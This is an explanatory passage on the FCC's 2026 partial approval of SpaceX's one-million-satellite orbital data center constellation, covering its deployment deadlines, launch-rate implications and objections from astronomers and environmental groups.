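A large American constellation needs approval from several authorities. The FCC licenses its radio frequencies and reviews its plans for avoiding debris, while the Federal Aviation Administration licenses the launches. The United States must also register the frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, and ground stations abroad need permission from their host countries.

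SpaceX applied for its constellation on 30 January 2026, according to an FCC notice (2026), and won approval on 25 November. It was the first company to get permission for data centers in orbit. The agency granted only part of the application and deferred the rest (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 meters long and fly at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). Google's example altitude falls within that range.

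According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), SpaceX has to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the one million approved by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Even without replacing any old satellites, launching the last half million in two years would take about 5,000 Starship flights a year at 50 satellites each, compared with the 180 a year assumed in Google's forecast for cheap launches.

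Starcloud hopes to launch 88,000 satellites, and Blue Origin 51,600. Caleb Henry, of the market research firm Quilty Space, told Novelly that companies may be requesting more than they will build so they don't have to raise the number later. The totals may therefore overstate how crowded orbit will become.

The FCC did not weigh the effects on the environment or astronomy, saying they were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed", and argued that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, praised SpaceX's safety record in its comments on the application, but also asked for a review of launches, re-entries and the combined effects on astronomy.

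Environmental and scientific groups had called for federal reviews months before the decision, Gohd (2026) reported in July in *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism*. The environmental law group Earthjustice has petitioned for a single study of all the proposed constellations under the National Environmental Policy Act. SpaceX says the law does not apply to satellites in space. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also asks how existing laws and treaties would apply to data centers in orbit.

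Pultarova (2026) reported in *Pollution and collision risks* on 7 December that opponents in the United States and abroad were still looking for ways to overturn the approval. A joint study of the constellations would make sense, since they would share the same orbits and atmosphere. The study could also delay Google's plans for large constellations, even though Google's example cluster has only 81 satellites.
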